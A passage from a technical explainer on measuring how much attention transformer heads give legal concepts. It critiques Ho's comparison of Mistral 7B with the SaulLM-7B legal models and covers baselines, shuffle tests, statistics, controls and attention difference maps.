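The subtraction removes the start marker. The head in the example gives the concept a share of 0.59, slightly above the correct baseline of 0.48. Without any filtering, the head would seem to give the concept too little attention, because its share would be 0.16, compared with 0.29 if attention were divided evenly among all visible tokens, including the start marker.

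Position also matters in passages of realistic length. Suppose a passage has 100 tokens after the start marker, and five of them make up the phrase "notice of retrenchment". If the phrase occupies positions 11 to 15, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives it an average share of 0.11, counting only the rows after the phrase. If it occupies positions 81 to 85, the average is 0.054. A study that compared a condition at the beginning of one section with a role at the end of another could therefore find a twofold difference caused entirely by position.

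A high baseline also leaves little room to detect attention above chance. When the concept's expected share by chance is 0.94, no head can exceed it by more than 0.06. Passages with the span somewhere in the middle and plenty of text on both sides are more useful than passages that open with it.

For a single token, a simpler correction is to divide the weight it receives by the number of tokens that can attend to it, as Wong and colleagues did to compare sinks at different positions. In the example, "notice" receives 0.65 from three tokens, an average of 0.22, while "the" receives 0.30 from four, an average of 0.075. This removes the advantage of being visible to more rows, but early tokens keep some advantage because early rows divide their attention among fewer tokens and give each of them more. Ran-Milo and colleagues dealt with that by counting only the rows in the second half of each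 text.

An even spread of attention is only the simplest baseline for chance. Many heads consistently give more weight to certain positions, such as the token just before the current one, regardless of content. To score such heads, Vig and Belinkov averaged the weight for each pair of positions over many sentences and measured how far the weights in individual sentences departed from that average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The head that always attended to the previous token scored 0.004. These averages can also provide a stricter baseline, which is the share the concept would receive if the head used its average weights for those positions. Vig and Belinkov used only the first ten tokens of each sentence to have enough data at every position. A legal study would therefore need many passages to do this for whole sections of a statute.

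### What a careful study looks like

The best precedent for these checks comes from biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a language model can learn to predict a missing amino acid from the others much as it predicts a missing word. Vig, Madani and colleagues asked in *BERTology Meets Biology* (2020) whether the heads of five such models attend to binding sites, the places where a protein attaches to other molecules. Nobody had labelled the binding sites in the training data, so any preference for them had to come from learning to predict amino acids.

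Instead of adding up all the weights, they counted only the large ones:

$$p = \frac{\text{number of pairs with weight above } 0.3 \text{ in which the second token is in a binding site}}{\text{number of pairs with weight above } 0.3}$$

The threshold removes the many small weights that a head spreads over a sequence. The analysis also excludes special marker tokens and any head with fewer than 100 large weights in the whole dataset. An appendix gives a version without the threshold, which is the same calculation as the attention share.

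Binding sites made up 4.8% of the positions. In the three models with the BERT design, the most focused heads directed 48.2%, 50.7% and 45.6% of their large weights to binding sites. A fourth model, ProtAlbert, had 22 heads above 50%. In the fifth, ProtXLNet, the most focused head reached only 15.1%, and the average across heads was 6.2%, slightly above the 4.8% background rate. Vig and colleagues could not tell whether ProtXLNet differed because of its architecture or its training.

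The background rate is a fair baseline here because these models have no causal mask, so every token can attend to every other. To test whether a head exceeded it, they compared the proportion of binding sites among strongly attended pairs with the proportion among all pairs. They also used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. If you tested Mistral 7B's 1,024 heads at the usual 5% level, you should expect about 51 to pass by chance, so the correction would require each head to pass at about 0.005%.

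As a further check, they shuffled the attention weights. For each token, they randomly reassigned its weights among the tokens it attended to, then looked again for the most focused head. (They had first tried an untrained model and a model trained on scrambled sequences, but neither produced any weights above 0.3.) In a separate test of attention to individual amino acids, one head gave proline 98.3% of its attention, while the best head after shuffling gave it 7.6%. The best head for glutamine gave it 7.1%, well above its background frequency of 3.8%, and the difference was highly significant even after the correction. But the best head after shuffling gave glutamine 9.2%, so the significance test alone would have wrongly suggested that a head specialized in it.

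Shuffling also works for legal passages, with two adjustments. The weight on the start marker must stay where it is, because shuffling could otherwise move it onto ordinary words, and the other weights can move only among tokens that the causal mask leaves visible. In the five-token example, the original arrangement gives the concept the highest share that any shuffle can produce. But there are so few possible arrangements that one shuffle in four produces the same share, which means the filtered share of 0.73 is compatible with chance.

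The threshold is harder to transfer. In the example, no weight outside the first column exceeds 0.3, so the share with the threshold is undefined. After the change to the row for "the", only one does, and it isn't on the concept, so the share is 0. Vig and colleagues had 5,000 proteins, but with a handful of short passages, most heads would have too few weights above the threshold, so the version without it is safer.

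Their significance test also treats each pair of tokens as independent evidence, but pairs within a passage are not independent, since a single word that attracts attention can supply dozens of them. Seven 200-token passages together contain over 140,000 pairs that the mask permits, enough to make almost any difference look significant even though the sample is only seven passages. It is better to calculate one share per passage and test whether the result holds across passages. This also prevents a long passage from outweighing several short ones, as it does when the formula pools all the passages.

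Vig and colleagues stated that their results show an association and don't establish that attention to binding sites affects a model's predictions. The checks rule out chance as an explanation for a high share, but a head that passes them may still respond to the wording rather than the concept.

### Getting the weights out of the model

A researcher who asks a model for its attention weights may get an empty list. *Attention backends*, a guide to Hugging Face's widely used Transformers software, describes several ways to carry out the same attention computation. The basic method, called "eager", builds the full table of weights in memory. The faster methods, including the default, SDPA, rearrange the calculation to reduce traffic to and from memory. They never hold the complete table, so they have no weights to return. Researchers can get the weights by selecting the eager method when loading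 the model.

The memory needed to store the attention weights grows with the square of the passage's length. For a passage of 300 tokens, Mistral 7B's 1,024 heads produce about 92 million weights, or roughly 0.2 gigabytes at two bytes each. For a judgment of 8,000 tokens, the figure is over 130 gigabytes. The software permits a custom attention function, which can avoid storing all the weights by calculating the share inside each layer and then discarding that layer's table.

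If a researcher registers a custom attention function without a matching mask function, the software passes no mask to the attention layers, and the causal constraint can disappear without warning. Tokens would then attend to later tokens, and every share and baseline would be wrong. Another common mistake is to write a mask with ones for visible tokens and zeros for hidden ones. The software adds the mask to the scores, so a zero leaves a token visible, and only minus infinity hides it. Two checks catch both errors. Each row of attention weights should sum to one, apart from rounding, and all weights on later tokens should be exactly zero. The second check is more important because a row without a mask also sums to one.

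### Models that lack ordinary weights

Mistral 7B and SaulLM-7B use ordinary softmax attention in every layer, so the formula applies to all of their heads. Some newer models have layers that the formula does not cover. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* counted the designs of 101 language models with public architectures. Fifteen combined attention with layers related to linear attention, and seven used Mamba or similar recurrent layers.

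Kimi K3, a large open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, is a prominent example. Raschka reports in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that 69 of its 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention. Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026) explain in a primer on the model that the derivation of linear attention begins by removing the softmax. According to SGLang, a project that develops software for running language models, such a layer keeps a summary of fixed size and overwrites it as each token arrives. It doesn't compare the current token with every earlier one, and it never produces a row of positive weights that sum to one. A researcher could calculate how much each earlier token contributed to the summary, but the contributions might be negative, and a share of them wouldn't mean the same thing as a share of attention weights.

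An attention share for Kimi K3 would cover 24 layers and leave out the other 69, through which information about the concept can also pass. The measure has the same limitation for smaller models such as Qwen3.8-27B, which has 48 linear attention layers and only 16 with softmax attention (Raschka, *LLM Architecture Gallery*).

The softmax layers in both models are gated, which makes their attention weights harder to interpret. A gate is a learned, input-dependent multiplier that scales a head's output after the weights are applied. A head could put 0.6 of its weight on "notice" while the gate scaled its output to almost zero. Gates also weaken attention sinks, according to Su and colleagues, presumably because the gate can switch a head off without one. An unfiltered share would therefore tend to be higher in a gated model than in an ungated one, even if the two treated the concept alike.

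Other designs change what a row of attention weights contains. In Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose model weights Moonshot published on 4 November 2026, a learned selector now limits each token in the 24 softmax layers to at most 2,048 positions, and the rest get zero weight. A short statutory passage fits within that limit, but in a long judgment the chance baseline has to count only the selected positions. In GLM-5.4, the middle layers run twice for every token, so each head there has two sets of attention weights. On the second run, the head attends to the positions selected on the first and to a window of 128 tokens.

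OpenAI's gpt-oss models have a sink that isn't a token. Fu and colleagues describe it as a learned number added to the softmax denominator, where it acts as a virtual token that absorbs attention. In the earlier example, the words "notice was given" had scores of 2, 1 and 0, which ordinary softmax turned into weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. With a virtual sink whose score is 3, the weights become 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032. They sum to 0.356, and the other 0.644 goes to the sink, which has no column in the table. Rescaling each row to sum to one restores the original weights exactly, so the row-averaged share works as before. Without rescaling, the check that every row sums to one fails, and pooling gives more influence to rows where the virtual sink absorbed less attention.

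Ordinary attention is still in use. Raschka's gallery includes a 33-billion-parameter coding model, released on 24 October 2026, whose 52 layers all use softmax attention with shared keys and values, much like Mistral 7B. The formula would apply to every head in this model, but a study of legal training would also need a version of it trained on law.

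## Comparing a general model with its legally trained version

To see what legal training changed, researchers give the same passage to the general model and the legal one, calculate each head's attention share in both, and subtract one from the other. The legal model's shares aren't enough because a head may have had the same share before legal training.

### Share change by head and by layer

For head *h* in layer *l*, and a passage *p*, the share change is:

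$$\Delta_{l,h}(p) = \text{share}^{\text{trained}}_{l,h}(p) - \text{share}^{\text{original}}_{l,h}(p)$$

If a head gives the concept 0.12 of its attention in Mistral 7B and 0.15 in SaulLM-7B-Base, its share change is +0.03. The two shares are comparable because each head in SaulLM-7B-Base started from the weights of the same head in Mistral 7B. Changes add up across training stages. If the head's share is 0.14 in SaulLM-7B-Instruct, continued pre-training changed it by +0.03, instruction fine-tuning by −0.01, and the two together by +0.02.

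Mistral 7B yields 1,024 share changes per passage, so researchers usually average the 32 heads in each layer:

$$\bar{\Delta}_{l}(p) = \frac{1}{32} \sum_{h=1}^{32} \Delta_{l,h}(p)$$

These layer means are easy to plot, but opposite changes cancel out in them. If sixteen heads change by +0.05 and sixteen by −0.05, the mean change is zero. Averaging the absolute changes distinguishes this case from a layer that hardly changed. The mean also hides how a change is spread across heads. A mean of +0.01 can come from a small rise in every head, or from one head that rose by 0.32 while the other 31 stayed the same.

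### Ho's comparison

Ho calculated the share changes from Mistral 7B (version 0.1) to SaulLM-7B-Base and to SaulLM-7B-Instruct for each of the seven passages. The shares exclude attention to the start marker, as in Vig and Belinkov's work, and attention to punctuation. As a result, if a head puts 90% of its attention on the start marker and punctuation in both models, a share change of 0.01 amounts to only 0.001 of all its attention.

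Ho accepts that attention is not completely interpretable but gives several reasons to measure it. Earlier research had linked particular heads to grammatical features. Training directly updates the weights that produce queries and keys, so a change in attention reflects that training fairly directly. There was also evidence, some of it from work on saving memory, that attention matters for the quality of a model's output. *Model Tells You What to Discard* (2023) describes a system that stores only the keys and values each head seems to need, based on its attention pattern. In a fine-tuned Llama model with 65 billion parameters, the system discarded 44.9% of the stored data. GPT-4, used as a judge, still preferred the compressed model's answers to the full model's in 44% of comparisons. With no loss of quality, the figure would be about 50%. Tokens that receive little attention can therefore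 often be discarded, but this does not show that a model relies more on a phrase whenever the phrase's share of attention rises.

Ho's last reason is that attention is a "dataset-independent" measure of how much models use legal concepts. Legal test sets are expensive, and their quality depends on how expert the annotators are and how well they agree. Measuring attention shares avoids one of these problems, since nobody has to decide the right answer to a legal question. But someone still has to choose a passage and mark a span, and annotators disagree about spans too. The results also depend on how the passages relate to the training data. Six of the seven passages come from Indian statutes, and Colombo and colleagues list no specifically Indian source in SaulLM-7B's legal corpus.

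Ho summarised the 1,024 share changes for each concept with three statistics. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, kurtosis how heavy its tails are, and entropy how evenly the values spread over a set of ranges. In the table, "Base" and "Instruct" are the two SaulLM models, each compared with Mistral 7B.

| Concept | Skewness, Base | Skewness, Instruct | Entropy, Base | Entropy, Instruct | Kurtosis, Base | Kurtosis, Instruct |
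|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | −0.33 | +0.39 | 1.38 | 1.52 | 6.32 | 5.44 |
| Definiendum | −1.69 | +0.27 | 1.11 | 1.29 | 14.05 | 10.02 |
| Evidence object | −1.65 | +0.60 | 1.37 | 1.48 | 9.74 | 7.24 |
| Permissible action | −0.84 | −0.16 | 1.38 | 1.71 | 7.37 | 4.08 |
| Prohibitory action | +1.14 | +1.33 | 1.27 | 1.29 | 12.35 | 11.43 |
| Role | −0.88 | −0.08 | 1.40 | 1.37 | 6.85 | 6.80 |
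| Fact elements | −0.77 | −0.23 | 1.61 | 1.63 | 5.55 | 5.06 |

Skewness was negative for six of the seven concepts in the Base model, and Ho concluded that continued pre-training had drawn attention away from most legal concepts, sometimes to an extreme extent. After instruction fine-tuning, skewness rose and kurtosis fell for every concept, and entropy rose for all but one. Ho took this to mean that instruction fine-tuning had moderated the effects of continued pre-training, stabilised the model and spread the changes over more heads.

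The layer means were small. For fact elements, evidence object, definiendum and role, they rarely fell outside the range from −0.01 to +0.01, and Ho saw no difference between the models. For condition, evidence object, permissible action and prohibitory action, the share rose slightly in earlier layers and often fell in later ones. Evidence object is on both lists, and so in effect is role, which Ho cites as another case of the later fall. The two descriptions are compatible if the changes were tiny but followed a pattern, though it's hard to tell such a pattern from noise without a measure of uncertainty.

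Ho concluded from these results that legal training affects concepts unevenly, and that legal models' effectiveness therefore varies with the concepts a task involves. The second claim goes beyond the measurements, which didn't include performance on any task. Ho also concluded, from a separate set of attention maps, that training had altered existing attention patterns without adding new ones corresponding to legal concepts.

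### What the three statistics measure

Skewness can't show whether attention to a concept went up or down. Its formula subtracts the mean from every value, divides by the standard deviation, and averages the cubes:

$$\text{skewness} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{h=1}^{n} \left( \frac{\Delta_h - \bar{\Delta}}{\sigma} \right)^3$$

Share changes can be negatively skewed even when average attention to the concept rises. For example, if nine of a model's ten heads have a share change of +0.01 and the tenth has −0.05, the mean change is +0.004. The standard deviation is 0.018, so the nine heads lie a third of a standard deviation above the mean and the tenth lies three standard deviations below it. Averaging the cubes of these distances gives a skewness of (9 × 1/27 − 27)/10 = −2.67, which is more negative than any figure in Ho's table.

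Adding 0.02 to every share change would raise the mean by 0.02 but leave the skewness the same. The negative skewness for SaulLM-7B-Base therefore means that the largest departures from the average were mostly downward, but it does not show whether attention rose, fell or stayed the same on average. The layer means do show direction, and according to Ho they were almost always higher after instruction fine-tuning, for most concepts. So the claim that the second stage raised attention relative to the first has better support than the claim that the first stage lowered it.

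Kurtosis uses the fourth power instead of the third, so extreme values count even more. It also divides by the standard deviation, so doubling every share change leaves it the same. Kurtosis can therefore fall even when training disturbs the model more. The ten heads above have a kurtosis of 8.1 and changed by 0.014 on average, ignoring signs. If five heads had instead risen by 0.05 and five had fallen by 0.05, the average size of the change would be more than three times as large, but kurtosis would be 1, its lowest possible value. The drop that Ho found for all seven concepts might mean that the model was more stable, or that more heads had moved a long way from Mistral 7B.

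To calculate entropy, Ho sorted the 1,024 share changes into 11 bins, the number a standard rule gives for that many values. With *p* as the proportion of heads in each bin:

$$\text{entropy} = -\sum_{b=1}^{11} p_b \ln p_b$$

Bins usually have equal widths between the smallest and largest values, so a single extreme head can change how all the others are binned. If the share changes are spread evenly from −0.011 to +0.011, each bin is 0.002 wide and entropy is at its maximum of 2.40. If one head then moves to +0.099, the bins become five times as wide, the other 1,023 heads fall into only three of them, and entropy drops to 0.94. A rise in entropy after instruction fine-tuning could therefore simply mean that the most extreme head became less extreme.

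This entropy also doesn't measure how widely the effects of training spread across heads, as Ho takes it to. If every head rose by exactly 0.02, the effect would be perfectly even, but all the heads would fall into one bin and the entropy would be zero. A better way to answer Ho's question is to rank the heads by the size of their changes and count how many of the largest account for half of the total. The mean, the median and the proportion of heads that rose all show the direction of the changes better than skewness does.

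### A thousand heads but one passage

The 1,024 values behind each figure come from heads of the same model and are not independent, so the results are less precise than that number suggests. In Mistral 7B, each group of four heads shares its keys, so a change that makes the key of "notice" match more queries can raise the weight on "notice" in all four heads at once. All the heads in a layer also take their input from the same residual stream, and a change in an early layer alters the input to every layer after it.

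Even if the heads were independent, their number would be the wrong sample size. The 1,024 heads are all the heads the model has, so their mean share change is exact for that passage and that pair of models. Counting more heads would not show whether another passage about the same concept would give a similar result.

Ho had one passage per concept, so we can't estimate how much the results vary between passages. Suppose the mean share changes in some layer, for five passages about evidence objects, were +0.012, −0.006, +0.003, −0.009 and +0.005, which average +0.001. A researcher with only the first passage would report that legal training raised attention to evidence objects, and one with only the fourth would report that training lowered it.

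Uneven effects across concepts are hard to interpret. The condition in Ho's set comes from section 25F of the Industrial Disputes Act, and the role comes from section 7(1) of the Prevention of Money-Laundering Act. The two spans differ in length, position, vocabulary and number of word pieces. If training changed attention to one more than to the other, any of these differences could be the reason. Two passages about the same concept might well differ as much as Ho's seven do.

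Ho calls the results preliminary and recommends repeating the work with more models, passages, concepts and jurisdictions. The study is therefore best read as a demonstration of the measurement and a source of hypotheses.

### Do early layers handle higher-level concepts?

Ho's most ambitious inference is that legal training improved Mistral 7B's use of legal concepts in its broad, high-level processing and often reduced it in its narrow, low-level processing. This inference rests on the rise in earlier layers and the fall in later ones, and on earlier research that, according to Ho, showed that a model's first layers attend broadly and capture higher-level concepts, while later layers attend narrowly to lower-level ones.

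Ho cites four works for this account of layers: the GPT-2 study by Vig and Belinkov, *Model Tells You What to Discard*, *Extending Token Computation for LLM Reasoning* (Liao and Vargas, 2024), and *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Liao and Vargas averaged the attention of the heads in each layer of a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, and Yu, Wang and colleagues did the same for a chat version of Llama 2.

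| Work | First layers | Middle layers | Last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and Belinkov | many heads with diffuse attention in the first two; strongest focus on determiners in the first four | closest match to grammatical relations | longest distances; strongest focus on proper nouns |
| *Model Tells You What to Discard* | more heads that attend to all tokens | mostly special tokens, such as the start marker | more heads that attend to all tokens |
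| Liao and Vargas | words that carry meaning | much attention on "is", "the" and line breaks | not described separately |
| Yu and colleagues | fairly even attention in the first two | attention sinks | nearby tokens in the final layer |

Three of the four works support the idea that attention is broad in the first layers. The findings differ for the last layers, where only Yu and colleagues describe the narrowing that Ho's account requires. *Model Tells You What to Discard* found that the last layers resembled the first, and Vig and Belinkov found that the deepest layers attended over the greatest distances.

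None of them supports the claim about higher-level concepts in early layers, and Vig and Belinkov report the reverse. They call determiners, which early heads targeted, a lower-level construct. They suggest that the heads favouring proper nouns appear in late layers because recognising a name may require the broader context available there. Liao and Vargas come closest to Ho's reading, since they found more attention to meaningful words in an early layer than in a middle one. But a word such as "spoon" can be meaningful without expressing a high-level concept.

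The pattern may have simpler explanations. Training on so much legal vocabulary may have made SaulLM-7B better at assembling split words such as "retrenchment", which would raise the share in early layers. Counting only the last piece of each word would help check this. A fall in the middle layers might come from a change in how strongly words such as "the", which Ho's filter leaves in, act as attention sinks. Both explanations are guesses, but a researcher could test them on the same three models.

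### Separating legal training from other training

Both SaulLM models were also trained on general instructions and other non-legal text, so the comparison with Mistral 7B measures the combined effect of their legal and non-legal training.

Training a model to follow general instructions can change its attention even without legal data, and the change can differ between early and deep layers. *Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) compared LLaMA with Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of it that other developers had trained to follow instructions. Each model processed the same sentences with and without an instruction attached. In the early layers, the instruction altered the attention of all three models. In the deeper layers, its effect weakened in LLaMA but grew stronger in Alpaca and Vicuna. A prefix of meaningless text didn't produce this effect. Ho's passages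 had no instructions attached, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to them.

More recent work suggests that instruction tuning builds on attention patterns that already exist, much as Ho concluded about legal training. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) summarises earlier findings that instruction tuning adjusts attention heads to capture relationships relevant to the instructions. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) examined heads that help represent the task a prompt sets. These heads largely overlapped between base models and their instruction-tuned versions, although the base models had fewer of them for most tasks. If general instructions are enough to make a model build on existing patterns, finding the same in SaulLM-7B-Instruct is weak evidence of an effect specific to legal training.

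Training settings also affect attention. Liao and Vargas fine-tuned a model with and without dropout of 0.1 on the output of the attention layers, which randomly switches off a tenth of the values there during training. With dropout, the model gave much less attention to words like "is" and "the". If developers trained a legal model with different settings from the general model, its attention could shift towards meaningful words of every kind, including legal terms.

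A fair test therefore needs control models that had similar training without legal text. The easiest one to obtain is Mistral's instruction-tuned model, which Jiang and colleagues made from Mistral 7B with public instruction data. Version 0.1 of that model is a closer match than version 0.2, because Ho's general model was also version 0.1. According to *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026), version 0.2 of Mistral 7B dropped the sliding window that limits how far back each token can attend, and increased the context length to 32,000 tokens.

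It is still an imperfect control because its instruction data differed from SaulLM's. The table lists what each comparison can isolate, including comparisons that would require new models.

| Trained model | Compared with | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| SaulLM-7B-Base | Mistral 7B | legal text, some general text and instructions, and the extra training itself |
| SaulLM-7B-Instruct | SaulLM-7B-Base | general and legal instructions |
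| SaulLM-7B-Instruct | Mistral's instruction-tuned model, version 0.1 | legal text, legal instructions, and a different set of general instructions |
| SaulLM-7B-Instruct | SaulLM-7B-Base tuned on the same general instructions only | legal instructions |
| SaulLM-7B-Base | Mistral 7B trained on as much non-legal text, with the same settings | the legal content of the text |

Colombo and colleagues trained a version of SaulLM-7B on general instructions alone, but the models they announced for release were SaulLM-7B and SaulLM-7B-Instruct. Someone else could probably recreate the unreleased version, since instruction fine-tuning took only 16 graphics processors. The control in the last row matters most for claims about legal text, but it requires far more computing, since continued pre-training of SaulLM-7B ran on 256 processors. A substitute that avoids this computing would be an existing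 version of Mistral 7B trained further on another subject, such as mathematics, though its amount of training and settings would not match.

Such a control could change the interpretation of Ho's results. If a medical model showed the same small rise in early layers on "notice of retrenchment", the most likely cause would be further training on formal text of any kind. There would be much stronger evidence that legal text had an effect if only the legal model showed the rise.

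### A comparison from outside law

A study of chatbots offers a useful contrast because the training had a narrow aim and the researchers also measured behaviour. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow preferences that users stated earlier in a conversation. For example, a user might say they don't like jazz, talk about other things, and then ask what to do in New Orleans. A model fails if it recommends jazz clubs.

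Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a Mistral 7B model on conversations of this kind. They used the model's own responses to prompts that reminded it of the preference as the training answers. They then removed the reminder and inserted up to ten unrelated turns before the question, so the model had to learn to take account of the preference unprompted. They trained on 80% of the topics and tested on the rest.

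The researchers summed the attention from the model's response tokens to the preference text, then divided it by those tokens' attention to the whole input. Across 100 test examples held out from training, the preference's share rose consistently, by up to 4.97%. That is the maximum, so the typical rise was smaller, and it is unclear whether the figure means percentage points or a relative increase. In four examples that they plotted in detail, attention to the rest of the conversation showed no consistent change.

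The change in behaviour was much larger. In a related test, users mentioned a preference only in passing while discussing something else. The share of hotel recommendations that respected it rose from 15% to 74%, and for restaurants the share rose from 2% to 55%. A modest rise in attention can evidently accompany a large improvement in behaviour, so we can't conclude from Ho's tiny layer means that legal training did little.

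The study also suggests that attention is not always a reliable guide to performance. Models did worse when users implied a preference through their choices than when they stated it outright, but Zhao and colleagues saw no obvious difference in attention between the two situations. They suspect that interpreting an implied preference involves internal processes that attention plots don't show.

The percentages from the two studies aren't directly comparable. Ho counted attention from every token in a passage and excluded the start marker and punctuation. Zhao and colleagues counted only attention from the response and divided by attention to all of the input. Their training also rewarded the model for using the text they measured, whereas SaulLM-7B's training didn't target "notice of retrenchment". Zhao and colleagues had no control model fine-tuned on similar conversations without preferences,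 so some of the rise may come from practice with long conversations.

Still, their choice of where to measure is worth copying. Ho's models only read a passage, so much of the measured attention comes from tokens to which the concept is irrelevant. A legal study could follow the provision with a set of facts and a question, such as when a retrenchment became illegal, and measure attention from the answer. Both models should process the same answer text. Otherwise, their shares might differ only because one model wrote a longer answer.

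### A sound design

A study needs many passages for each concept, drawn from different statutes and cases. The number depends on how much the results vary. Suppose the change in share that remains after all the controls has a standard deviation of 0.008 between passages. A study would then need about 34 passages to have an 80% chance of detecting a true average change of 0.004 at the usual 5% level, and about 128 to detect a change of 0.002. For layer means within 0.01 of zero, like most of Ho's for several concepts, a few dozen passages per concept would be a reasonable start.

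Each passage also needs a matched control span. The researcher calculates the share change for both spans, in the legal model and in a control model with non-legal training, and then combines the four figures:

$$\text{net}(p) = \left[\Delta^{\text{legal}}_{\text{concept}}(p) - \Delta^{\text{legal}}_{\text{matched}}(p)\right] - \left[\Delta^{\text{control}}_{\text{concept}}(p) - \Delta^{\text{control}}_{\text{matched}}(p)\right]$$

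For example, a layer's mean share in the legal model might rise by 0.012 on the concept and 0.009 on the matched span, a difference of 0.003. If the control model's figures are 0.005 and 0.004, a difference of 0.001, the net change is 0.002. Five-sixths of the original 0.012 rise would then not be specific to legal concepts or legal text. The unsubtracted figures belong in the report as well, because large changes can cancel and leave a net change near zero.

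An interval around the average net change shows how far it might shift with other passages. The usual method is a bootstrap:

1. From a collection of, say, 40 passages, draw 40 at random, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep every head, both spans and all the models together for each passage drawn, and calculate the average net change.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

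Bootstrapping the five imaginary evidence passages, which averaged +0.001, gives a range from about −0.006 to +0.008. This range is probably too narrow, as bootstrap intervals tend to be with so few passages. Resampling heads instead of passages would make the interval misleadingly narrow, because it would treat the 1,024 heads as independent evidence. If several passages come from the same statute, the bootstrap should resample whole statutes, because passages from one statute share vocabulary and drafting style.

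Multiple comparisons remain a problem even with good intervals. Seven concepts and 32 layers make 224 averages, and about 11 of their 95% intervals would exclude zero by chance if legal training had no effect. Researchers can reduce the number of comparisons by deciding in advance which layers count as early and late. To make claims about individual heads, they can pick the most promising ones on half of the passages and test only those on the other half.

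Resampling passages doesn't capture variation between training runs. SaulLM-7B-Base came from one run, and another run with the same text in a different order might have changed different heads. Repeating the pre-training several times would be expensive. A partial check is to look for the same pattern in the larger SaulLM models, which Colombo and colleagues built on Mixtral, another general model from Mistral. The heads in these larger models don't match those of Mistral 7B one-to-one, so the comparison would have to use broader features, such as the average net change for each concept in the first and last thirds of the layers.

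## Drawing and reading maps of attention changes

A share change is one number per head, so it can't show which tokens gained or lost attention, or which tokens the attention came from. To see that, researchers draw a head's attention as a grid, called a map, and compare the maps of two models. Ho measured shares and also compared maps, and the claim that legal training added no new attention patterns is based on the maps.

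### From one grid to a difference map

The basic display is a grid with a row for each token an attention head is processing and a column for each token it can attend to. Darker cells show higher attention weights, and the causal mask leaves the cells above the diagonal empty. A head that always attends to the previous token produces a stripe just below the diagonal, and an attention sink produces a dark column.

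Mistral 7B has 1,024 such grids for every passage, too many to read one at a time. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) presents BertViz, an open-source program with more compact displays. BertViz's head view lists the passage's tokens in two columns and draws lines from each token on the left to the tokens it attends to on the right, with heavier lines for larger weights. Its model view shows every head as a thumbnail, with one row per layer and one column per head, so a user can scan the whole model and enlarge any head that looks interesting.

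These displays are good for generating hypotheses. Vig gave GPT-2 a sentence in which a doctor asks a nurse a question, followed by one beginning with "She" or "He". In one head, "She" attended strongly to "nurse" and "He" attended more to "doctor". Vig concluded only that the model may encode gender bias, and evidence from two sentences and one head supports little more than that.

Other tools compare a model before and after training. *Attention Flows* (DeRose, Wang and Berger, 2020) shows the attention of BERT and of a fine-tuned version in one display. The fine-tuned model had learned to judge whether a sentence answers a question. In one example, the word "what" attended to the answer in the fine-tuned model but not in the original. The doctoral thesis *DeformAr* (Younes, 2025) places BertViz displays from before and after training side by side. A difference map subtracts the general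 model's attention grid from the trained model's, cell by cell, and shows gains in one colour and losses in another. The cells line up only if both models split the passage into the same tokens, as Mistral 7B and SaulLM-7B do.

### Subtracting scores or weights

A researcher can subtract either attention scores (before softmax) or attention weights (after softmax), and the two resulting maps can look very different. For example, in the general model, the row for "given" in "notice was given" has scores of 2, 1 and 0. The table shows what each map would contain for this row after two possible changes.

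| Scores after training | What the map subtracts | notice | was | given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 3 | scores | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| 5, 4, 3 | centred scores | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 4, 3 | weights | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 2, 0 | scores | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| 2, 2, 0 | centred scores | −0.33 | +0.67 | −0.33 |
| 2, 2, 0 | weights | −0.20 | +0.22 | −0.03 |

If a row's scores change from 2, 1 and 0 to 5, 4 and 3, the weights don't change, but the score map has +3 in every cell, as if the head had started attending more to everything. To remove this false signal, the researcher centres the scores before comparing the models by subtracting the row's average from each one. The average includes only the tokens that the mask leaves visible.

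If the scores become 2, 2 and 0, the weight map shows a loss on "notice", but this is not evidence that training weakened the match between "given" and "notice". Scores of 1, 1 and −1 would produce the same weights, and in that case "was" keeps its score while the other two fall. A loss on a weight map therefore means only that a token's score fell relative to others in its row.

Weight maps also exaggerate changes in places where attention was already strong. If one token's score rises by Δ and the others stay the same, its weight α becomes:

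$$\alpha' = \frac{\alpha e^{\Delta}}{1 - \alpha + \alpha e^{\Delta}}$$

When a token's score rises by 1, a weight of 0.50 increases to 0.73, but a weight of 0.01 increases only to 0.027. The two changes look identical on a score map, while on a weight map one is about 14 times as large as the other. Decreases in small weights are even more limited, since a weight of 0.01 can't fall by more than 0.01. Score maps can instead make a negligible change in weight look large. If a token's score climbs from 10 below the highest in its row to 7 below it, the map shows +3, but the token still has less than a thousandth of the row's weight.

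Both maps are therefore worth drawing, and the attention weights are enough to draw them. According to Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, the Transformers software returns attention weights after softmax. The natural logarithm of a weight equals its score minus a constant for the row, and centring removes the constant. Centred log weights therefore equal centred scores, except where the computer has rounded a tiny weight to zero.

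### What Ho subtracted

Ho describes the maps as differences in "raw attention scores" but doesn't define the term. "Raw" suggests scores from before softmax, which fits Ho's explanation elsewhere of attention scores in terms of how far queries and keys overlap. But Ho adapted Vig's code to compute the attention shares, and Vig calls the output of softmax "the attention score". The standard software also returns the weights after softmax, so getting the scores from before it would have taken extra work. "Raw" might therefore just mean that the maps show single cells instead of shares.

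Researchers in the field use the terms too loosely to settle what Ho's maps show. Younes, for example, uses "attention scores" for the grids that the models produce and "attention weights" for the learned matrices behind the queries, keys and values. Ho's maps seem more likely to show weights, and the code that Ho promised to publish would confirm whether they do.

### Two heads from Ho's study

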